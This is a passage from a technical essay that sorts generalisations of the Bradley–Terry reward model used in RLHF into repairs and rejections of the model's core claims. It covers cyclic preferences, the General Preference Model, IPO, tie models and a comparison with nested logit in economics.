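The matrix $W$ makes the second part skew-symmetric, as in the General Preference Model. Huang and colleagues base the design on a theorem from game theory, that any table of pair scores splits in exactly one way into a difference of two potentials and a remainder that averages to zero for every response. The potential of a response is its average score against all of them. For the running example, the split is:

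| Pair | Log-odds | Scalar part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ over $b$ | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.700 |
| $b$ over $c$ | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.700 |
| $c$ over $a$ | 0.405 | −0.295 | 0.700 |

The cyclic part is one third of the sum of the log-odds around the cycle, here 2.10. Under the product rule, this sum is zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the same condition for a general link function, and whether the data satisfy it depends on the function chosen. Another link function would fit the earlier frequencies of 70%, 70% and 75%, but the log-odds leave a cyclic part of 0.20 in each pair. A trained model can therefore have a large cyclic part even if none of the people who supplied the data have cyclic preferences.

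In practice, the split isn't clean either. A clean split requires the embeddings to average to zero, but in one trained model Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), for vectors of length 1. They conclude that the embeddings may have absorbed some of the ranking. So $r$ is not quite the reward that a Bradley–Terry model would have learned.

### The dispute with the General Preference Model

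Huang and colleagues built their model because they think embeddings alone handle clear winners badly. With $k = 1$, for example, the General Preference Model can't represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. A response beats only those whose vectors lie within the half-circle ahead of its own, and the vectors of a cycle can't all fit in one half-circle because they have to surround the origin.

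Huang and colleagues also claim that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle whose members can't all be beaten by a single winner. Their proof doesn't show this when $k$ is 2 or more. It gives each member of the cycle the same coordinates in every plane, then shows that no vector beats them all. But longer vectors can produce the same scores in one plane, which leaves another plane for the winner, as in the construction they use a page earlier.

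A version of the claim holds for exact scores. Suppose five responses are spaced evenly round a circle, and the score of one against another is the sine of the angle between them plus the sine of twice that angle. Because these scores need all four dimensions of a model with $k = 2$, and each response's scores add up to zero, the five vectors must also add up to zero. The scores of any sixth response against the five then add up to zero, so it can't beat them all.

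Two more dimensions would solve the problem, and a hybrid model has them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the hybrid can be written as a General Preference Model whose vectors begin with $r(y)$ and a constant. Using either model therefore means giving up the same claims, and the disagreement is about which one learns faster. On artificial data with a cycle and a clear winner, the hybrid found the winner sooner and reached higher accuracy.

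On real comparisons the differences are small. Huang and colleagues used RewardBench 2, in which a model has to pick the best of four responses:

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model (best size) | Hybrid (best size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| 8 billion parameters | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

On questions with several correct answers, the hybrid scored 74.5% and the larger model 73.5%, which correspond to 76 and 75 correct answers out of 102. They take this lead as evidence that the hybrid handles ties better.

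When training a policy, they reweight the preference function in each round $t$, multiplying the scalar reward by $1 + 1/\sqrt t$ and the cyclic part by $1 - 1/\sqrt t$. The cyclic part therefore has zero weight in the first round and only 0.42 in the third, when the reward has 1.58. With the smaller preference model, the resulting policy won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.9% for SPPO with a Bradley–Terry reward. Much of that gain may come from a better-trained reward, since the cyclic part had so little weight.

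A hybrid model keeps the reward and adds a term, which can outweigh the reward difference, as it does for $c$ against $a$ in the table of log-odds. So although this seems the mildest of these changes, the scalar claim no longer holds, and neither do the other two claims, which depend on it.

### The case for keeping the reward

Some defenders of rewards accept that preferences can be cyclic but argue that a reward handles such preferences well enough. Xiao and colleagues use standards from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. One standard, Condorcet consistency, requires a method to rank a response first if it beats every other response by majority. Another, pairwise majority consistency, requires the method to return the majority's ranking whenever the pairwise majority preferences form a ranking.

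A fitted Bradley–Terry reward fails both criteria in general, but Xiao and colleagues prove that it meets them if exactly one person judges each pair. With one vote per pair, the Borda count behind each response's fitted reward is its number of wins, so a response that beats all the others has the highest count, even if there are cycles among those others.

The assumption is realistic about the number of votes, less so about the pairs, since it requires a judgment on every pair of responses to a prompt. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's practice of giving annotators four to nine responses at a time, which makes 6 to 36 pairs. (If the annotator ranks them, as the passage they quote suggests, no cycle can arise within a prompt.)

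A larger weakness is that the theorem concerns the recorded votes rather than the population's preferences. Suppose that 60% of people prefer $a$ to each of nine other responses. With one independent vote per pair, $a$ wins all nine comparisons only 1% of the time, so the data will usually have a different winner or none. When a response does win every comparison, its best-fitting reward is infinite, the problem that led Azar and colleagues to IPO. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of RLHF "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of hiring a second annotator.

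Xiao and colleagues' other defence concerns variety. If 60% of people prefer $a$ to $b$, a model that always answers $a$ never gives the response the other 40% prefer. They propose that the model should produce $a$ and $b$ in the ratio 60 to 40, and match people's preferences in the same way for every other pair where possible. They prove that a distribution matching every pair exists exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Its probabilities are then proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, so a reward model supplies them directly.

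*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) studies games whose payoff can be any function $\Psi$ of the preference probability, and shows that no smooth $\Psi$ makes the policy match people's preferences exactly. For example, if there are two responses and $\Psi$ is increasing, the majority's choice $a$ has a higher payoff than $b$ against either opponent, so the equilibrium policy always chooses $a$, whether 60% of people prefer it or 99%. Many choices of $\Psi$ do satisfy Condorcet consistency and the stricter Smith consistency, which requires the policy to choose only among the top responses, even when they form a cycle. But Smith consistency also requires the preference function to treat the two orders of a pair symmetrically, which several models in current use don't guarantee.

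Adding a KL penalty to the game restores variety, but no single penalty makes the policy match every preference. With a reference policy that gives both responses equally often, matching a 60% preference takes $\beta = 0.247$ and matching a 90% preference takes $\beta = 0.182$. In RLHF, $\beta = 1$ matches both, but developers who use a smaller penalty lose this advantage. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 60% preference produces a policy that gives response $a$ 98% of the time.

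## Which criterion sorts the methods consistently

The verdicts so far have rested on different grounds. A margin was a repair because developers can delete it from the loss. A tie model was one because it changes only how a preference becomes an answer. Someone free to pick a new reason for each method could defend almost any sorting, so one criterion should cover them all. It should meet three demands:

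- It doesn't rest on what researchers say about their own work.
- It gives the same verdict to models that predict the same answers in every possible experiment, even if their formulas look different.
- It counts at least some generalisations of the Bradley–Terry model as rejections.

"Every possible experiment" matters because an ensemble of guesses and a population of three groups can make the same predictions about the first vote on every pair but different predictions about the second. They are therefore different hypotheses, and a criterion may classify them differently. The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model is a General Preference Model in another notation, so a criterion that classified those two differently would be flawed.

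### The methods, claim by claim

In this table, "kept" means the model implies the claim, and "dropped" means the model allows the claim to be false. The entries describe people's preferences before an annotator turns them into recorded answers.

| Change | Scalar claim | Difference claim | Logistic claim | Common-judge assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin or scaled loss | kept | kept | kept | kept |
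| Ties and graded ratings | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Ensemble of guesses at one reward | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Several heads, weights set by the prompt | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Normal or unknown link function | kept | kept | dropped | kept |
| Free spread for each pair | kept | dropped | dropped | kept |
| Mixture of judges | kept for each judge | kept for each judge | kept for each judge | dropped |
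| Several heads, weights set by each user | kept for each user | kept for each user | kept for each user | dropped |
| Distributional preference learning, normal version | kept for pooled votes | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Safe RLHF | kept for each attribute | kept for each attribute | kept for each attribute | kept |
| Non-linear additive differences, three or more attributes | dropped | dropped | dropped | no shared reward |
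| IPO | dropped | dropped | dropped | no shared reward |
| Preference function, General Preference Model, hybrid model | dropped | dropped | dropped | no shared reward |

The last column covers more than disagreement between people. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), the compared items are possible outcomes of an event, and the outcome that occurred serves as the hidden judge. The fitted scores reflect how often an outcome wins a comparison, which differs from how often it occurs.

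IPO's row is based on its objective, which is defined for any table of preferences, including cyclic ones, whereas the objective of RLHF is defined only if there is a reward to maximise. The row may look harsh because IPO's loss can also be read as a least-squares fit with a linear link function. But a training loss alone doesn't determine which hypothesis about choice its user holds, and the table sorts those hypotheses. The same applies to the Bradley–Terry loss. Someone who accepts that preferences are cyclic and treats the fitted reward as a summary of win rates has given up all three claims, even with the same code.

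### What researchers call their changes

No decision about the core is recorded, so the closest evidence for Lakatos's own criterion is how researchers describe their changes, but those descriptions are a poor guide to the mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues have "Beyond Bradley-Terry Models" in their title, yet they say that their approach, which drops all three claims, generalises the Bradley–Terry model. Afsharrad and colleagues' method keeps all three, although their title begins "Beyond Binary Preferences". Both teams call their own work "principled" and an older method "ad hoc". Afsharrad and colleagues apply "ad hoc" to the margin term, which keeps every claim. Zhang and colleagues apply it to preference functions that read both responses at once, because the prompt template and output layer vary between implementations. Those functions keep none of the claims. Both terms seem to describe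 how carefully someone built a method, which has little to do with what the method assumes.

Methods that drop transitivity also get opposite labels. Raheja and Pochhi name two key assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, that preferences depend only on reward differences and that preferences are transitive, and write that violations of these assumptions motivate "extensions". *Mind the Gap* (2026), a theoretical study of losses for preference learning, instead concludes that methods that handle cycles by classifying pairs "effectively abandon the reward modeling paradigm".

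If keeping the logistic function were enough to make a method a repair, nearly every method would be one, because the function excludes almost nothing without a difference of rewards inside it. It is still the best candidate for the model's core if we ignore the labels and look at what researchers keep when they change everything else, since it appears in margin losses, tie models, the General Preference Model and the hybrid.

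### Criteria that admit too much

Nesting doesn't depend on labels, but it is far too broad a criterion. The General Preference Model and the hybrid both contain the Bradley–Terry model as a special case. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proves that its general framework, which gives each response a distribution of scores, also reduces to Bradley–Terry under particular assumptions. Without such assumptions, comparing score distributions can produce cycles.

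*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* places the General Preference Model in an older line of work that generalised von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, to allow cyclic preferences. Under the nesting test, all of these count as repairs, but the result for the General Preference Model depends on a detail of training. The version with vectors of length 1 only approximates Bradley–Terry and so fails the test.

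The role criterion, which picks out the claims that later results depend on, worked better in the Newton case. Here it classifies IPO as a repair, because IPO keeps RLHF's formula for the best policy and only replaces the reward with a win rate. Nash learning nearly counts as a repair for the same reason. Any method that ends with one number per response will count as one, wherever the number came from. The criterion identifies what policy training needs, which may help in choosing a core, but not what a method assumes about people.

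### A criterion that is too strict

The criterion that a repair must keep the core's prohibitions has the opposite fault if we apply those prohibitions directly to recorded answers. Suppose the core contains all three claims and therefore forbids violations of the product rule. Rao and Kupper's tie model then counts as a rejection because its decided votes violate that rule. An ensemble whose averaged forecasts form a cycle also counts as a rejection.

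Position bias causes the same trouble. Let a judge follow the Bradley–Terry model except that the answer shown first gets a bonus of 1. The developer shows each pair in both orders equally often and averages the results. For a reward difference of 1, the better answer wins

$$\tfrac12\big[\sigma(2) + \sigma(0)\big] \approx 0.690$$

of the time, and for a difference of 2 it wins 0.842. If $a$ is 1 above $b$ and $b$ is 1 above $c$, the product rule would require 0.833 for $a$ over $c$. A term for position would therefore count as a rejection of the Bradley–Terry model, although it concerns only the layout of a page.

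The exact condition that Pukdee and colleagues give for a Bradley–Terry fit depends only on the recorded odds. It is the right test of whether the model fits a dataset, but it can't show whether a misfit comes from people's preferences or from how someone collected them.

### Separating the preference from the record

Each of these mistakes applies a claim about preferences to something else, such as the votes left after removing ties or a developer's forecast. The remedy is to keep the two apart:

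1. State the core before classifying anything. Say which of the three claims it contains, and whether it includes the common-judge assumption.
2. Separate the hidden preference from the process that records it. The recording process covers whatever an experimenter could change without changing what any person prefers, such as the answer buttons, the order on the page or the choice of whom to ask.
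3. Call a change a repair if every stated claim still holds of the hidden preference, and a rejection if at least one can fail.

The philosopher Ernan McMullin made a similar distinction in 1976. Lakatos had counted all the background assumptions behind a prediction as part of the theory. McMullin objected that theories of measurement are additional to the theory itself, and Allan adopts McMullin's usage. Poincaré's defence of Neumann fits this distinction, since he changed the assumption about what brightness measures and kept the one about the direction of the vibrations.

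Davidson's tie model shows how the separation works. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) proves that it is exactly a "gated" model, in which one step determines whether there is a verdict and another determines its direction. Write $d$ for the reward difference. Dividing the model's three weights by $\sqrt{\gamma\gamma'}$ leaves $e^{d/2}$ for one response, $e^{-d/2}$ for the other and $2\nu$ for a tie, so

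$$P(\text{verdict}) = \frac{\cosh(d/2)}{\cosh(d/2)+\nu}, \qquad P(y \text{ wins} \mid \text{verdict}) = \sigma(d).$$

The Bradley–Terry model describes which option people prefer when they don't declare a tie, and whether they declare one is part of the recording process. Changing $\nu$ alters how often people declare a tie, but not the probability that they prefer one option over the other when they don't.

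Rao and Kupper's model is less straightforward because one can split it in two ways. In their account, the judge has an impression that follows the Bradley–Terry model and reports it only if it is strong enough. One can also write the model with a gate, but then the direction of the verdict no longer follows a logistic curve. With $\nu = 3$ and a reward difference of 1, the better response wins 81% of the verdicts, whereas the judge's impression favours it 73% of the time.

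The two accounts make the same predictions when a tie button is present. Without the button, the first predicts 73%, and the second predicts 81% if the gate only filtered out some answers. Until somebody runs that experiment, the formula is compatible with both accounts, and a method should count as a repair if at least one of them keeps the core. Otherwise the verdict would depend on how an author happened to write the model.

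### Is the choice of core a convention?

One objection is that the criterion is circular, because anyone can make a method count as a repair or a rejection by choosing what to call the core of the Bradley–Terry model.

This is largely true. Hall's exponent is a rejection if the core of Newton's programme includes the law of gravitation, and a repair if the core is only the three laws of motion, as Dotan and Milli have it. But verdicts relative to a given core are still informative, because people who disagree about the core can agree on what follows from each choice. Relative to the two assumptions that Raheja and Pochhi list, a normal link function is a repair because it violates neither, while a method that drops transitivity is a rejection, even if they would call it an extension. Anyone can check both results with a short proof.

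There are also only six possible cores, fewer than the objection suggests. The logistic claim includes the difference claim, which includes the scalar claim, so the three claims yield three cores, each with or without the common-judge assumption. A weaker core, such as "people have preferences", would make every generalisation a repair and fail the third demand. The core must rule out something that a single judge could do under fixed conditions.

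The model's intended use can narrow the choice further. The penalised objective depends on the spacing between rewards, which Kallus recovers without the logistic claim. The scalar and difference claims are therefore the natural core for developers who train policies with that objective. Someone using the model for another purpose could reasonably choose differently.

### Saving a core with hidden structure

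The more serious objection concerns the recording process. If we may add hidden structure between preferences and answers, we can protect any core from any result. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies people who attend to only part of the difference between two responses and lean towards a default. One can write the log-odds of their recorded choices as

$$\ell(y,y') = \alpha(y,y')\,\big[r(y)-r(y')\big] + \delta(y,y'),$$

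where $\alpha$ is a positive number that represents attention and $\delta$ is the pull of the default. The paper shows that without further restrictions reward, attention and defaults are observationally equivalent, so that a whole continuum of explanations fits the same choices.

In the cyclic example, the log-odds are 0.847 for $a$ over $b$, 0.847 for $b$ over $c$ and −0.405 for $a$ over $c$. If the three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and attention is 1, defaults of −0.153, −0.153 and −2.405 reproduce the cycle exactly. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 would also reproduce it, with different defaults. The hidden preference satisfies all three claims in both versions, but no set of votes could show that it doesn't.

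The answer is to compare what each rescue still forbids. A rescue keeps a claim only if some possible result would refute the rescued model and would not refute the same model without that claim. Here is how several rescues fare when one judge compares the same responses many times:

| Addition to a Bradley–Terry preference | Results that would still refute the model | Claims kept in substance |
|---|---|---|
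| A free default for each pair | none | none |
| Free attention for each pair, no default | a cycle of majority choices | scalar |
| A default that is a difference of two response scores | any violation of the product rule | all three |
| A fixed bonus for the first position | violations of the product rule within one order, after subtracting the bonus | all three |

If an attention model leaves $\alpha$ free, we can number the responses by rank and choose $\alpha$ to match every frequency, provided that no majority preferences form a cycle and no pair splits evenly. The difference claim then rules out no data that the scalar claim alone would allow. For anyone whose core includes the difference claim, such a model is therefore a rejection in substance. It could become a repair if something else fixed $\alpha$, such as a measurement of how long the judge looked at each answer.

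The third row has a different problem. Suppose people favour concise answers by a fixed amount for each response. That amount adds to the reward, so the recorded choices fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. If $a$'s true reward is 1 point higher than $b$'s, but $b$ gains 2 points for its familiar format, people choose $a$ only 27% of the time. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that such a default is not what people would want on reflection, and the fit does not reveal it. Adding the default still counts as a repair, even though a method can keep the whole core and learn the wrong reward.

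For mixtures, the result depends on how much the experimenter can record. If each judge has a stable reward function and casts repeated votes that can be traced to them, the model is refuted when even one judge violates the product rule. If the reward function changes between votes at unknown times, only the triangle inequality can be tested. The logistic and difference claims then add no testable prediction, because any process in which each choice follows some ranking would satisfy the same inequality.

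A good repair of the Bradley–Terry model makes a new prediction. For example, someone could use Tversky's idea about presentation to attribute cycles to the side-by-side display, while still claiming that a scalar describes people's overall impressions. This repair predicts that the cycles will disappear when people see one answer at a time. If they persist, the additive-difference model describes the preference itself.

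### How economists classified nested logit

Economists faced a similar question about the conditional logit model, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model that Daniel McFadden published in 1974 to describe choices such as how to travel to work. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Nobel Prize's account of his work, describes the derivation. Each person picks the option with the highest utility, which is partly determined by observed characteristics and partly by factors the analyst can't see. If the unseen parts are independent and follow a double exponential distribution, the probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of its observed utility, up to a scale. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

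The model inherits a property of Luce's axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives, by which the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Gerard Debreu objected in 1960 that this can't be right for close substitutes. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and a company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The odds between the car and the red bus must stay at 1 to 1, so the model predicts that each option gets a third of the commuters, which means many drivers switch to a bus just because a second colour is available.

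Nested logit, which Moshe Ben-Akiva and McFadden introduced in the 1970s, allows the unseen parts of utility to be correlated within a group. Let $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, be smaller when the options in a group are more alike. If the car and both buses have the same observed utility,

$$P(\text{car}) = \frac{1}{1+2^{\lambda}}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the car keeps a third of commuters, as before. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it keeps 41%, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero its share approaches half.

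According to the Nobel Prize account, nested logit "relaxes" the independence assumption, and ordinary logit is a special case of a wider family. Economists thus treated the change as a repair. Their treatment of another model suggests that they were not using the nesting test. McFadden also proposed the "mother logit", in which the score of each option may depend on the characteristics of all the others. It too contains ordinary logit, but Hess, Daly and Batley (2018), in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, place most versions of it outside the paradigm, and McFadden himself used it as an alternative against which to test the independence property.

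The two models differ in what they rule out. In random utility theory, as Hess and colleagues define it, each choice follows some ordering of the options, though the ordering may vary. Adding an option can therefore never make an existing one more popular, and pairwise choice probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequality. Nested logit satisfies both conditions, while a mother logit model can violate the first. Hess and colleagues note that independence of irrelevant alternatives was a property of ordinary logit, not of random utility in general. Economists could therefore give it up without abandoning what they regarded as the core of the theory.

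They also classified models by their predictions rather than their psychological stories, as the demand for equal verdicts requires. Hess and colleagues list Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects among those consistent with random utility, although it describes people discarding options one feature at a time, which does not resemble maximising utility. A hierarchical version of the theory is equivalent to a form of nested logit.

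They also note that a reference point that exists before the choice, such as a commuter's current journey, can change a person's utilities without breaking the theory. The theory generally fails, however, if the utility of one option depends on the characteristics of the others on offer. ArmoRM, a multi-head model, is a repair for a similar reason, since its weights depend on the prompt and not on the competing response.

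The precedent supports the method of sorting more than it supports any particular core for the Bradley–Terry model. When two options are compared, nested logit gives a choice probability of $\sigma(d)$ if they are from different groups and $\sigma(d/\lambda)$ if they are from the same group. A utility difference of 1 gives 73% in the first case and, with $\lambda = 0.5$, 88% in the second. Economists call this change a repair, but it violates the difference claim, so it would be a rejection for someone whose core includes that claim.

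The economists' core also neither requires nor rules out the common-judge assumption. The founders of random utility theory applied it to one person's repeated choices, and McFadden applied it to populations with varied tastes. A mixture of Bradley–Terry judges would therefore be a repair by the economists' standard, while the General Preference Model would be a rejection, because it allows stronger cycles than the triangle inequality permits.

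Economists protected utility for practical reasons. It connects choice models to the rest of microeconomics and lets analysts estimate what people would pay for a shorter journey. Hess and colleagues say they prefer to stay within the utility framework where they can. Economists therefore chose utility as their core partly because of its role, and what that core prohibited then determined how the models were sorted.

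### Verdicts that hold for every core and verdicts that flip

Under all six cores, the repairs include margins, scaled losses, tie models, graded ratings, ensembles that estimate one reward, and heads with weights set by the prompt. Preference functions, the General Preference Model and the hybrid are rejections under all six because they drop even the scalar claim. Non-linear additive differences among three or more attributes are also rejections under all six when treated as a model of preference, as is IPO when treated as a method that no longer assumes a reward.

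The remaining verdicts depend on the core:

| Change | It is a repair if the core | Number of cores, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or unknown link function | leaves out the logistic claim | 4 |
| Mixture of judges, or weights set by each user | leaves out the common-judge assumption | 3 |
| Free spread for each pair | contains the scalar claim but not the difference claim | 2 |
| Distributional preference learning, normal version | contains the scalar claim and nothing else | 1 |

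The counts don't measure how likely each verdict is to be right, since the six cores aren't equally reasonable. If the core is the scalar and difference claims, a new link function is a repair and a free spread for each pair is a rejection. The mixture of judges could be either, depending on whether the Bradley–Terry model was meant to describe a crowd's pooled votes or only each person's choices.

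Safe RLHF's separate models of helpfulness and harm are repairs under every core, but the method as a whole fits neither list because it has no model of overall preference to test.
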